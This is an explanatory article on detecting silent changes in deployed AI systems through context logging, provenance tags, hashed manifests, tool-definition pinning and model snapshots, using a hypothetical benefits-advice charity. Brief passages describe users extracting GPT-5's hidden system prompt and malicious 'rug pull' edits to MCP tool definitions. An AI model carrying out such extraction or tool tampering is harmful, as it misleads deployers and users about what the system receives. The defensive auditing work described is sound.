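# Logging, versioning and testing context to detect silent changes in deployed AI systems

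## What a deployed model is given, and what can change unseen

A deployed AI system is a language model that people use, together with the text and software around it. The model's name, such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 5.5, identifies only part of the system. Each answer also depends on instructions that a company places before the user's question, on documents and settings sent with the question, and on the hardware that runs the model. A company can change any of these overnight without changing the name. A silent change is one that the company makes without telling the people who rely on the system.

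Software engineers have long handled a similar problem in ordinary programs by logging the inputs, keeping numbered versions of the parts and rerunning a fixed set of tests after each edit. Teams that build on language models have adopted these practices, but the practices work best for someone who can see the parts. The provider is the company that runs the model. The deployer is the organisation that builds a product on it, and an outside auditor is a third party, such as an academic or a journalist, with no privileged access to either.

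A hypothetical charity that advises people on welfare benefits has an assistant on its website. The charity pays to use a provider's model, and its software sends requests to the provider's servers through an API (application programming interface). The charity has written its own instructions for the model, given it two tools and built a searchable index of benefit rules. A visitor types, "I work 20 hours a week and have two children. Can I get help with my rent?"

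### What reaches the model along with one question

A language model takes in and produces tokens, which are chunks of text about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. *Token counting*, in Anthropic's developer documentation, gives a count of 14 tokens for the instruction "You are a scientist" plus the message "Hello, Claude", and 403 for a one-line question about the weather plus one simple tool. Everything the model receives for one response is its context, which must fit in the context window, a limit measured in tokens. The limit for Claude Fable 5.1 is a million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026).

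The charity's context opens with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the visitor normally doesn't see. These tell the model to discuss only benefits, write plainly and never promise an award. The tool definitions come next. A tool is a function that software can run on the model's behalf, and its definition gives its name, description and required inputs. One of the charity's tools calculates an entitlement from income and household size, and the other books a call with a human adviser.

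To use the calculator, the model outputs structured text that names the tool and fills in the inputs. The charity's code does the calculation and sends the model a second request with the result attached. The model then writes the reply. One question from a visitor can therefore produce two or more contexts. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* shows the same steps for a weather lookup. Some tools, such as web search, run on the provider's servers, so the deployer receives results from code it does not control.

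The model gets the benefit rules through retrieval. Before sending the first request, the charity's software searches its index for passages close to the visitor's question and adds them to the context. If a colleague replaces one leaflet in the index, the answer about rent may change even though nobody has edited the prompt. Many products also have memory, where the software inserts notes from earlier conversations into later ones. The charity's assistant keeps no notes between visits, but within a visit its software sends the conversation so far with every new message.

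The harness is the program that assembles the context, runs the tools and passes their results back to the model. How it does this can matter as much as the wording of the prompt. When a conversation nears the window's limit, some harnesses have the model summarise it and then start a fresh window from the summary, a step called compaction. From then on, part of the context is text that the model wrote. The token count of the same text can also change between models. Anthropic's newer tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, splits the same prompt into roughly 30 percent more tokens than models before Claude Opus 4.7 did. A harness that drops old messages at a fixed token count would drop them sooner after such an upgrade.

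Managing all of this is usually called context engineering. Tobi Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, favoured the term over "prompt engineering" in a post of June 2025, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy then gave it a much larger audience. Breunig (2025), in *Prompts vs. Context*, recorded Karpathy's post on 25 June, in which he described the work as "filling the context window with just the right information for the next step". Two days later the developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted both posts and predicted that the name would last, since most people saw "prompt engineering" as a pretentious term for typing into a chatbot.

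That September, Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defined the phrase more fully as strategies for curating and maintaining the best set of tokens while the model runs, including tokens from outside the prompt. The article also warns that models recall information less accurately as the context window fills. A deployer who adds a long passage may therefore weaken an instruction elsewhere that nobody edited.

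### An answer as a draw from a distribution

Mei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models*, start from the standard description of a language model. Given a context C and weights θ, the billions of numbers that training has fixed, the probability of an output Y is a product over its tokens:

P(Y | C; θ) = ∏ P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, C; θ)

Each token depends on every token before it, so one different word early in a reply changes the probabilities of all the tokens that follow. The survey treats the context, C, as something a program assembles from instructions, retrieved knowledge, tool definitions, memory, the current state of the user or the world, and the user's request.

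Anyone looking for silent changes needs one more term, because the same context and the same weights can still behave differently on different machinery. Call that machinery the serving stack, s: the hardware, the inference software, the sampling settings and the routing that sends a request to one model or another. An answer y is then a draw from a distribution that depends on three things:

y ~ p(y | c, θ, s)

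The context can be split further, into c = (cᴰ, cᴾ). The deployer supplies cᴰ, which for the charity consists of its prompt, tool definitions, retrieved passages and the conversation its harness forwards. The provider adds cᴾ after the deployer sends the request, and deployers sometimes overlook it. When a request defines a tool, Anthropic inserts its own system prompt, which is 286 tokens long on Claude Opus 5.5 and 313 on the older Opus 4.1. The documentation gives the lengths but not the wording. In a May 2026 version of its page on token counts, Anthropic also mentioned tokens "added automatically by Anthropic for system optimizations", for which customers do not pay.

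People outside OpenAI discovered that GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) describes asking the model for the current date through the API in August 2025. It answered correctly, although the request contained no date. With the system prompt "speak french", it gave the right date in French, so the developer's prompt had not replaced whatever contained the date. Another user had already extracted what looked like the hidden prompt, which included a default verbosity of 3 on a scale of 10. A developer's complaint on OpenAI's forum, *TO OPENAI*, quoted a version from the same day that instructed the model to avoid Markdown, LaTeX and tables unless asked.

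A later forum thread, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, contains the text that a developer obtained from GPT-5.2. This version accepts Markdown "when needed" and adds lines on tone, including a ban on openings such as "Great question". Users extracted both versions, and a model can garble its own instructions, although the verbosity passage is nearly the same in each. The versions also come from different models, so they do not establish that OpenAI edited the prompt under an unchanged model name. The date is a firmer example. If the provider inserts today's date, cᴾ changes every midnight, and a deployer who resends last month's request byte for byte sends the model a different context.

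Deployers cannot always cancel what the provider adds, either. OpenAI explains that its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, reserves the "root" and "system" instruction levels for hard rules that neither developers nor users can override.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Suppose the charity sends the rent question twice and gets two different replies. Nothing need have changed. At each step the model assigns every possible next token a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

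p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. With two candidates one point apart in score, the higher-scoring one gets 73 percent of the probability at T = 1 and 88 percent at T = 0.5. The software then picks a token at random with those odds. At a temperature of 0, it takes the top-scoring token each time, which engineers call greedy decoding, and the randomness should disappear. Not every deployer has this option now, because Anthropic stopped supporting the temperature setting with Claude Opus 4.7, according to OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers' models.

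Setting the temperature to 0 does not make a model's answers repeatable. For Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 distinct completions, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

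The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers to limited precision, so the order of addition matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the low-level routines, called kernels, split up their sums, which slightly shifts the last digits of the scores. The server would produce the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of simultaneous requests, but users can't see or control what others send. In the formula, s varies with the server's load, and an outsider sees a mixture over its values.

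Such tiny shifts matter only when two tokens are almost tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran the same text through a small Qwen model, both alone and in a batch of 32. The top token flipped at 62 of 32,640 steps, and all 62 were among the 4.3 percent of steps where the top two scores were within 0.05 of each other. A separate comparison of number formats, over the same number of steps, found no flips in 32-bit arithmetic, 45 in float16 and 320 in bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format.

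These small rates add up over a whole answer. In the baseline for their training experiments, which used school-level maths problems, 53.8 percent of generated answers differed somewhere between running alone and running in the batch. They also found that the effect depends on input length. Batching changed nothing with inputs of 512 tokens, but with 384 it shifted the scores at more than half the steps for some batch sizes. A tester who happened to use 512-token inputs would wrongly conclude that the system was deterministic.

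Hardware can also change a model's output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares greedy decoding across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, and finds substantial instability in bfloat16 and almost none in 32-bit arithmetic. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer vary the most, because a rounding difference in an early token can change all the reasoning that follows.

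Whoever runs the servers can prevent this variation. When He switched to kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions came out identical. These kernels are slower, though. In a separate test on a smaller model, an improved version took 42 seconds to process 1,000 requests, while the default software took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) builds on this work and describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used serving program. The charity cannot install either on its provider's machines, so a changed answer to a test question is only weak evidence that the system has changed. To detect a change, it has to compare many earlier answers with many later ones.

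### Where a change can enter, and who can see it

Any term of the formula can change silently. Someone may edit a prompt, as xAI did with its chatbot Grok, or a provider may change several parts of a product at once, as Anthropic did with its coding agent Claude Code in early 2026. A provider can also deploy new weights under an old name. Routing can select different weights for each request. Willison quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-5.1 Auto, a ChatGPT mode that sends each query to whichever model suits it best. The table shows what each party can ordinarily see when the deployer rents a model through an API.

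| Layer | Term | Provider | Deployer | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, deployer's | cᴰ | Yes, in each request | Yes | Only if the deployer publishes it |
| System prompt, provider's additions | cᴾ | Yes | Sometimes a token count or a partial description | Only if published, or by extraction |
| Tool definitions | cᴰ, cᴾ | Yes | Its own in full; documentation for the provider's | Guesswork from behaviour |
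| Retrieved text | cᴰ, cᴾ | The passages sent, not the deployer's index | Its own index and passages; results from the provider's search tools | Only what the answer quotes or cites |
| Memory | cᴰ, cᴾ | Whatever enters the context | Yes, if it stores the notes itself | At most the notes on the auditor's own test account |
| Reasoning effort | s, sometimes cᴾ | Yes | The setting it asked for, not always the effort applied | Rarely; response time is a hint |
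| Weights | θ | Yes | A model name | A model name, if the deployer discloses it |
| Routing | s, and through it θ | Yes, inside its own service | Partly, where the response names the model | No |
| Hardware and batching | s | Yes | No | No |

A deployer can request a level of reasoning effort, the amount of working a model produces before it answers, and not get it. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter ignored one way of setting effort on recent Claude models; from that day it passed the setting on. A deployer who used that setting could send the same request on the 21st and the 22nd, and Anthropic's servers would receive different instructions. OpenRouter put a notice in its documentation, where deployers could read about the change but their users had no reason to look.

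No column of the table is complete. The provider sees the passage that the charity retrieved but cannot know that the index also held a newer leaflet. The charity knows about the leaflet but not the number format. When one company is both provider and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, it can see nearly everything, and everyone else can see only what is in the auditor's column. A deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can inspect θ and s for itself, which the charity cannot do.

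A complete log of the charity's requests would show that the leaflet had been replaced, but not that the provider had swapped the model's weights. An auditor, who sees only the answers, might notice a change in either case but could not tell which one had happened. The question for logging, versioning and testing is which changes each practice reveals, and to whom.

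## Logging the context and tagging where each part came from

A context record stores exactly what the model was sent for one request. With good records, the charity could compare Monday's request with Thursday's and see which words differ. Ordinary chat histories and the default settings of common logging tools don't allow this.

### From outgoing request to stored record

The charity's software should copy each request after the last step that might alter it. That step may happen outside the harness, because many teams send their traffic through a gateway, a program between the harness and the provider that handles routing and costs. LiteLLM's *Claude Code* guide describes a gateway that can have a separate model summarise a long conversation and insert the summary as a system prefix. A copy made in the harness would then contain text that the model never received, so the deployer has to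 log the request as it leaves the gateway.

The software then splits the copy into its parts: the system prompt, each tool definition, each retrieved passage, each message and each tool result. Each part gets a provenance tag that records its source, time and version. The harness has to supply these tags while it assembles the context, because once passages have been joined into one string, nobody can reliably tell where each came from.

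Next, the software computes a hash of each part. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a string of 64 characters, and in practice two different texts never produce the same string. Matching hashes therefore mean identical text, so a hash can also serve as a version identifier. A single hash of the whole request would not be enough, because every visitor types something different and no two hashes would match.

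Daly's *Context Engineering for Commercial Agent Systems* recommends an append-only log, where software can add entries but not change old ones. Large texts go into a separate store, and the log entries refer to them. If the charity files texts under their hashes, a system prompt that appears in ten thousand requests is stored only once. The software then links the record to the resulting response and tool calls, using the identifiers the provider gives them.

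Suppose the visitor asks about rent, the assistant asks about pay, and the visitor answers. The model calls the calculator, and the harness sends a further request with the result. The record of that request might look like this, with invented values and shortened hashes:

| Field | Stored value | Source, time and version |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Request 3 of conversation 0007 | Harness, 4 November 2026, 10:14:22 |
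| Model and settings | example-model-5; medium reasoning effort; at most 800 output tokens | Settings file, version 12 |
| System prompt | Full text; hash 9f2c… | Prompt file, version 31, edited 28 October |
| Tool definitions | Calculator and call booking, in full; hash 41ab… | Tools file, version 9 |
| Retrieved passage | Full text of a paragraph on rent; hash c07e… | Leaflet 14, page 2, edition of 1 October; index built 2 November; relevance score 0.91 |
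| Earlier messages | The question about rent and the assistant's question about pay | Visitor, 10:12:40; response to request 1 |
| Newest message | "£13 an hour, and it's just me and the kids" | Visitor, 10:14:03 |
| Tool call | Calculator: weekly income £260, household of 3 | Response to request 2 |
| Tool result | £90 a week towards rent | Calculator software, version 4.2, 10:14:21 |
| Whole request | Hash of the exact bytes sent: 77d0… | Logging code |
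| Output | Full reply; response ID; reason for stopping | Provider, 10:14:27 |
| Provider's report | Model name example-model-5-0915; 2,140 input and 160 output tokens; no edits to the context | Provider, with the response |

If a colleague replaces leaflet 14 the next day, later records will show a new hash and edition for the passage, while those for the prompt and tools stay the same. The charity can find the change without reading any answers. The model name the provider reports may also show that a general name now points to a newer model, though the charity has to trust the provider on this.

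### The same fields in OpenTelemetry and PROV

The charity can use the log format defined by OpenTelemetry, an open standard for the records that programs produce about their own operation. Its basic unit is the span, which describes one operation with a start, an end and a set of named fields. Each model call, tool run or search of the index is its own span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives each field a requirement level. One level is "opt-in", which means that software leaves the field out unless someone turns it on.

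The W3C, which sets web standards, published a more general model called PROV in 2013. It uses three classes to describe how anything came to exist. An entity is a thing, such as a leaflet or a reply. An activity is a process that uses or generates entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program responsible for an activity. The table compares both models with the charity's record.

| Charity's record | OpenTelemetry level | PROV |
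|---|---|---|
| Provider's name | Required | Agent |
| Model requested | Required if available | Entity |
| Model named in the response | Recommended | Entity |
| Output limit, token counts, response ID | Recommended | Details of the activity |
| Reasoning effort | No field | Detail of the activity |
| System prompt, messages, reply | Opt-in | Entities |
| Tool definitions | Opt-in | Entities |
| Tool arguments and results | Opt-in | Entities that a tool run used or generated |
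| Retrieved passages | Opt-in; an ID and a score are enough | Entities |
| Source, version and hash of each part | No field on the model-call span | Links from an entity to its origin, plus details |

Logging any part of the context is opt-in. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* gives the example of Copilot, the coding assistant in the VS Code editor. Its telemetry contains model names, token counts and durations by default, but a user has to switch on a separate setting to capture system prompts, messages, tool definitions and tool results. With defaults like these, the charity's log would show that a call took place and how long it was. If the new leaflet were as long as the old one, the log would show no change.

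OpenTelemetry's reasons for the default are that the text is often sensitive and takes up a lot of space. For production systems, it recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting a reference on the span, although the format of that reference was still marked "TODO". Deployers can attach a hook, which is their own code, to upload the text. The hook should run even for spans that the monitoring system discards, which matters because many such systems keep only a sample. It can also edit the text, for example to remove names, and any content fields on the span then hold the edited version. The charity therefore has to compute its hashes before the hook runs if it wants to prove later what it sent.

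The standard is also still changing. Version 1.37 replaced separate events for each message with three combined fields, for system instructions, input and output (Greptime, 2026). OpenTelemetry told existing logging libraries to keep producing the old format unless the user opts in to the new one, so two services in the same product may log the same prompt under different field names. In June 2026 the project moved the generative AI conventions to their own repository. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), they had no official release by 21 August, and capturing content was still opt-in. The levels in the table come from the text before the move. A careful deployer would note in each record which version of the conventions it follows.

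PROV is better suited to tracing a part back to its origin. In PROV's terms, the charity's search is an activity that used leaflet 14 and generated a passage. The model call is another activity, which used the passage and generated a reply. The colleague who uploaded the leaflet is an agent. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to AI agents. It adds an AI agent as a type of PROV agent, and tool runs and model invocations as activities. Each invocation uses a prompt and a model, recorded with its name, provider and temperature, and generates a response.

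The example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A physics simulation scores the options for each layer, GPT-4o chooses one, and the choice feeds into the decision for the next layer, so one bad choice can spoil all the layers above it. An engineer can use the links to trace a faulty decision back to the prompt and the sensor data, or forward to every layer it affected. The evaluation consists of example queries on a workflow that imitates the printer's, so it shows that such tracing is possible but not how often it would find the fault. The first implementation also recorded only the agent's ID and name, although the data model has room for tool and model versions, which are more useful for detecting silent changes.

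### Keeping the retrieved text itself

Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, a log of retrieved documents only needs to contain an identifier and a relevance score for each document. That is enough to measure how well a search works, but if the charity stored only "leaflet 14" on 4 November, anyone who looks it up in December will find the December edition. A hash would show that the leaflet had changed, but the old wording can't be recovered from it, so the charity needs to store the text as well.

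Keeping every edition of the leaflet isn't quite enough either, because the passage the model received also depends on how the indexing software split the document and ranked the pieces. Daly's team let its search index become the only reliable copy of some of its data, and later found that rebuilding the index "shifted historical behavior". The team then moved the originals into permanent records and treated the index as a rebuildable copy. Daly applies the same rule to summaries, which should carry the hash of the source text and the version of the model and prompt that produced them. Daly describes one team's experience with commercial agents and gives no measurements, but the problem would arise for any deployer that edits its documents.

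Web pages need the same treatment more urgently. The charity controls its leaflets and could find an old edition, but a government page that its assistant read last month may have changed or disappeared.

### The transcript and the request

A saved transcript shows the conversation as a person would read it. It omits the system prompt, the tool definitions and usually the retrieved passages. It can also contain text the model did not receive. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes how the company's servers can remove old tool results and old reasoning after a request arrives, while the deployer's software keeps the full history. According to one version of the page, the servers removed all reasoning except that from the assistant's last turn by default. The model could therefore receive less than the deployer sent, even if the deployer had never configured the feature.

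Some frameworks save the unedited history. Agno, a toolkit for building agents, stores its session history independently of Anthropic's edits, so its database will include tool results that were missing from the model's context. The response from Anthropic's API does report the edits. An example in the documentation gives the type of edit and the amount cleared, which was eight tool results and 50,000 tokens, but not the remaining text. A deployer that saves this report and knows that the oldest results are cleared first can usually work out what was left.

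Anthropic also has beta features that compact the context on its own servers and let deployers add or remove tools mid-conversation. A tool list saved at the start may be wrong by the tenth message, so each request needs its own record, even though most of that record repeats the previous one.

A copy of the outgoing request doesn't include text the provider adds, such as Anthropic's system prompt for tool use. To detect some changes to that text, the charity can log the number of input tokens the provider reports. If it resends the same bytes and the number goes up, the provider has changed either the text it adds or the way it counts tokens. The text could also change without changing the number, because the new wording may be as long as the old and the reported number may leave out some of the added tokens.

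Tools that run on the provider's servers leave a larger gap in the log. When the model searches the web this way, the provider may run the model several times within one request, adding results as it goes. Anthropic's token-counting service counts tokens only for the first run. The charity sees one request and one response, while the later contexts exist only on the provider's machines. Even if the charity saves the search results that come back, it can't confirm that the model received them in that form.

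An outside auditor is worse off than the charity, because a test account yields a transcript and nothing more.

### What a record can and cannot prove

The record of 4 November establishes that the charity's software sent a certain paragraph about rent. It doesn't establish that the paragraph affected the reply. The model may have learned the same rule in training and would have given the same answer without the leaflet. In the notation used earlier, with d for the paragraph, the reply depended on it only if these two distributions differ:

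p(y | c, θ, s) and p(y | c without d, θ, s)

Software can log that a step used one text and generated another, but whether the output depended on that text must always be inferred. The log contains one output generated with the text and none generated without it. Inferring dependence requires an experiment, such as replaying the request without the text, or software that tracks how information flows through the system. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this distinction central to *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on tracing AI agents. Because more detailed logging doesn't reveal dependence, they advise anyone building an agent for later audit to log each step and spend the rest of the budget on the ability to replay, rather than on recording every token.

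They also distinguish influence from support. A false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it, and a leaflet can support a reply that the model would have written without it. Someone has to read both the leaflet and the reply to judge whether the leaflet supports it.

The model's own account doesn't establish which parts of the context it used. A reply that begins "According to our leaflet" may not have relied on the leaflet. Wang and colleagues class citations and written reasoning as the weakest kind of evidence about what an output depended on, since a model can cite a passage it didn't use or act on a memory it never mentions. Often the deployer doesn't get the full reasoning either, so the log lacks the material an investigator would look at first.

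Logs are more conclusive about what did not happen. If the charity's complete record doesn't contain the new leaflet's text, that text cannot have shaped the reply, unless it reached the model through something the provider added. This evidence alone could be enough to reject a complaint that the assistant "used the new rules too early". But the complainant would have to trust that the charity had not edited its log. Wang and colleagues found that none of the logging systems they reviewed was described as guaranteed against later tampering. This is a serious weakness when an outsider has to rely on the log, though it is acceptable when engineers are debugging their own product.

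### Storage and personal data

Agents that work for hours resend a long context at every step, so keeping complete records can seem to require a lot of storage, but most of that context is repeated. *TraceLab*, a public dataset from the SyFI group at the University of Washington, covers 665,453 model calls that 52 people made with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and July 2026. The calls used 114.2 billion input tokens, or about 172,000 per call. Of these, 109.2 billion were repeats that the provider could read from a cache, and 5 billion were newly appended.

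At roughly four bytes per token, storing every request in full would take about 457 gigabytes, and storing only the appended text would take about 20. The contexts grew by only about 1.15 billion tokens in total, less than the amount appended, probably because text that has dropped out of the cache counts as appended when the agent sends it again. Storing each part once, under its hash, would avoid most of this repetition. A million of the charity's requests, at 2,140 tokens each, would take about 9 gigabytes even without hashing, so storage costs give a small deployer little reason to log only the metadata.

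Personal data is a harder problem. The sample record contains a visitor's pay and family situation, and other visitors will mention illness, debt or immigration status. The usual remedy is redaction, where software replaces names, phone numbers and similar details with placeholders before storing the text. But redaction makes a record less useful for replay. If "£13 an hour" becomes "[amount] an hour", the model may well answer differently than it would have answered the original question.

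SyFI removes much more from the traces it invites others to contribute. It deletes all prompts, replies, tool inputs and file paths, and keeps model names, token counts, tool names, timings and random identifiers. Researchers can still use this data to study speed and caching, but they can't detect a reworded system prompt of the same length. The full session files stay on each user's disk, and users of Claude Code used theirs when they investigated its decline in early 2026.

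Hashing personal details instead of removing them lets the charity recognise a returning visitor without storing the person's name or number, but a plain hash is poor protection. A British National Insurance number has two letters, six digits and a final letter from A to D, which allows at most 2.7 billion combinations. An ordinary computer can hash them all in under an hour and look for a match. A keyed hash, which mixes in a secret key that the charity stores elsewhere, prevents this as long as the key doesn't leak. Short messages such as "yes, I'm disabled" can be guessed in the same way, so the charity should use keyed hashes for visitors' messages too.

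Most of what the charity needs to detect a silent change isn't personal. It can keep the system prompt, tool definitions and leaflets in full for years. It can put the visitor's messages, the calculator's inputs and the replies in a separate store that fewer staff can open, and delete them after whatever period the law allows or requires. Once they are deleted, nobody can replay the conversation of 4 November, but the record will still show which prompt and edition of leaflet 14 the model received.

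## Versioning prompts, tools and retrieved content

The charity can use its records to look up what the model received with any one question. But if complaints start on a Thursday, it first needs to know whether anything in its own setup has changed since Monday, and reading thousands of records to find out is slow. It can instead compare the context versions from the two days. A context version is a short identifier for the exact state of the prompt, tools, search index and settings.

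### Building a manifest

The software puts each component into a standard form before hashing it. Developers usually write tool definitions in JSON, a text format in which spacing and the order of fields make no difference to an ordinary program. Two files with the same content can therefore have different hashes. Sorting the fields prevents this. But a language model receives the text with its spacing and field order intact, so the standard form should remove only differences that disappear before the harness sends the request. If a prompt has a placeholder, such as one for today's date, the software should hash the prompt before filling it in, so that the version doesn't change every day.

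The software then hashes each component, lists the names and hashes in a fixed order in a file called a manifest, and hashes that file. If H is the hash function, xᵢ a component in standard form and nᵢ its name:

hᵢ = H(xᵢ)

v = H(n₁, h₁, n₂, h₂, … nₖ, hₖ)

The result, v, is the context version. Changing one character in any component changes that component's hash, which changes the manifest and therefore v.

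Suppose that on 9 November a colleague edits the charity's calculator tool. One of its inputs has the description "Household's weekly income in pounds", and the colleague changes "weekly" to "monthly", planning to update the calculator's code later. The two manifests might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

| Component | 8 November | 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 9f2c… | 9f2c… |
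| Calculator definition | a6d1… | **e03b…** |
| Call-booking definition | 58c7… | 58c7… |
| Calculator software | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Harness | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Retrieval index | b914… | b914… |
| Settings file | 7e20… | 7e20… |
| Model requested | example-model-5 | example-model-5 |
| Manifest (v) | 3c88… | **d15f…** |

The values of v differ, so something changed. The charity checks the list and finds that only the calculator's definition has a new hash. It fetches both texts from its store, and a standard comparison program identifies the one word that differs.

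Because of that word, the model now takes a visitor who earns £260 a week and passes a monthly income of about £1,127 to code that still expects a weekly figure. The calculator treats the visitor as earning more than four times the real amount and may find no entitlement, but the reply would still sound confident. If the charity also stores v in every context record, it can find each visitor who got an answer under the faulty version.

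### Prompts and the harness

Pinning a component means fixing it so that it changes only when the deployer decides. Prompts are the easiest part to pin because they are text that the deployer owns and can keep in Git, the version-control system that most programmers use for code. OpenAI used to store prompts for developers, with optional version numbers, but it scheduled that service to shut down on 30 November 2026 and told developers to move the text into their own application code (*Deprecations*).

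The manifest should also record the harness version, because the harness code determines what else goes into the context. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) describes an experiment in which Ben Sghaier and colleagues kept the model fixed across 35 harness releases. Tokens per task rose by over 70 percent, with no significant gain in the share of tasks solved. Tracking only the model's name would not have revealed why token costs rose.

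Outsiders can sometimes version a harness they did not write. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) ran 1,886 releases of five coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, and used a local server to intercept the first request each release sent to its main model, which allowed it to compare the opening instructions of every release. This method works only when the harness runs on the user's own computer. A chatbot's website assembles the context on the company's servers, where outsiders cannot intercept it.

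Some deployers also let the provider run the harness, as OpenAI does in the Agents API it released in September 2026. On 30 October, according to its *Changelog*, OpenAI made compaction run in the background by default. Deployers could turn this off, but if they did nothing, the compaction procedure changed without any change to their own files.

### Tools on other people's servers

The charity wrote both of its tools, but many products use tools that other organisations run. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting to them. The harness requests a list of tools from an outside server and puts their names, descriptions and inputs into the context. Whoever runs the server can therefore reword part of the model's input after the deployer has approved the tool. Security researchers call a malicious edit of this kind a rug pull. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025),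 a survey of MCP security, lists changeable tool definitions as a persistent weakness.

A hash check catches such edits. The harness stores a hash of each tool definition when someone approves the definition, and hashes the definitions again whenever it connects. If a hash differs, the harness withholds the tool from the model until someone has read the old and new text. New tools also need approval.

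Such a check would raise many alarms, most of them for ordinary maintenance. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that, by the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5 percent of servers' initial tools and deprecated another 22.1 percent. The share of remote servers that worked fell from 72.7 to 52.0 percent in twelve weeks. Reviewers who see harmless rewordings every week may start approving changes without reading them.

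The deployer has to hash the tool definitions the server sends, because public listings don't contain them. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) collected 72,606 version records for 21,643 servers from the public MCP registry, and none included a tool definition, since the registry's format has no field for one. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed registry descriptions for 89 days, warns against concentrating re-checks on servers that have changed often, because that misses too many descriptions that need re-checking. It recommends tying each approval to the exact content and regularly re-checking the whole list.

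*ETDI* (2025) proposes a stricter scheme in which the tool's maker signs each definition with a private key, so the harness can verify who issued it and that nobody altered it in transit. The maker can still sign a worse definition, so every change also needs a new version number and fresh approval from the user. The definition can include a hash of the server's interface contract, which formally describes the requests the server accepts and the responses it returns. The hash would expose some changes that leave the tool's description the same, but a server can still calculate something different under the same contract.

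*ProbeID* (2026) states that "a pinned version does not pin behavior". Its experiment ran 18 real MCP servers and sent each selected tool the same inputs three times. Ten servers gave identical results once the software had converted the responses to a standard form. Four did not, including a documentation server whose search ranking varied greatly from call to call. After 24 hours, 4 of the 59 tools had changed by more than their usual variation, but three of those belonged to a weather server, whose readings are expected to change. A day is too short to show how often developers rewrite their tools' code, but the experiment shows why deployers should store tools' results as well as their definitions.

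### Indexes, live search and memory

A search index consists of documents and their embeddings, the numerical representations that the software uses to find passages close to a question. To take a snapshot of the index, the charity can hash every leaflet and list the hashes in a separate manifest, along with the embedding model's name and the settings for splitting and ranking text. The hash of this manifest goes on the index's line in the main manifest. When someone replaces leaflet 14, the charity can trace the change from the main manifest to the index's manifest, and then to the leaflet.

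The snapshot should also include a copy of the finished index, since a rebuilt one may not match it. For example, the same leaflets will produce different embeddings if the company hosting the embedding model has updated it. A charity with a few hundred leaflets can easily copy its index, but a news site that adds articles every minute would need dated copies and a log of the changes between them.

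A deployer cannot pin live web search, because it controls neither the pages nor their ranking. The manifest can list the search tool's name and settings, but the results have to go in each request's record. A deployer also cannot pin a search index that the provider runs. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released healthcare configurations of its models whose web searches use a dedicated index of medical sources. A clinic can list the configuration's name in its manifest, but it has no snapshot of the index to hash.

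Memory needs different treatment because each user has their own. If the manifest included it, every user would have a separate version, and v would change whenever the software saved a note. A deployer can put the rules for writing and retrieving notes in the manifest and a hash of the user's notes in each record. Two users with the same v may still get different answers, but the deployer can check the records to see whether their notes differed.

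### Model snapshots and aliases

The model's name also goes into the manifest, but the same name does not always refer to the same model. A snapshot is a fixed set of weights, while an alias is a name that the provider can point at newer weights. Google Cloud's auto-updated aliases for Gemini models, for instance, move to each new stable version. OpenAI introduced the alias chat-latest on 5 May 2026 and announced new snapshots for it on five later dates, the last on 24 November. OpenAI recommends other models for production use.

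OpenAI's *API Overview* tells developers to expect behaviour to change between snapshots, and advises them to pin a version and run their own tests. A date in a model's name used to be a good sign that the version was pinned. In January 2026 OpenAI moved the name gpt-realtime-mini to a December snapshot, and developers who wanted the old model had to request gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06.

Undated model names are now harder to interpret because they can be either aliases or snapshots. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6, a name in the same format, is a snapshot. From the 4.6 generation on, Anthropic promises never to update the weights or configuration behind an existing name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that snapshots keep behaviour consistent, but the only one it lists is the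 undated gpt-6-astra. With no dated version to choose, a deployer has to trust that the name will keep referring to the same version.

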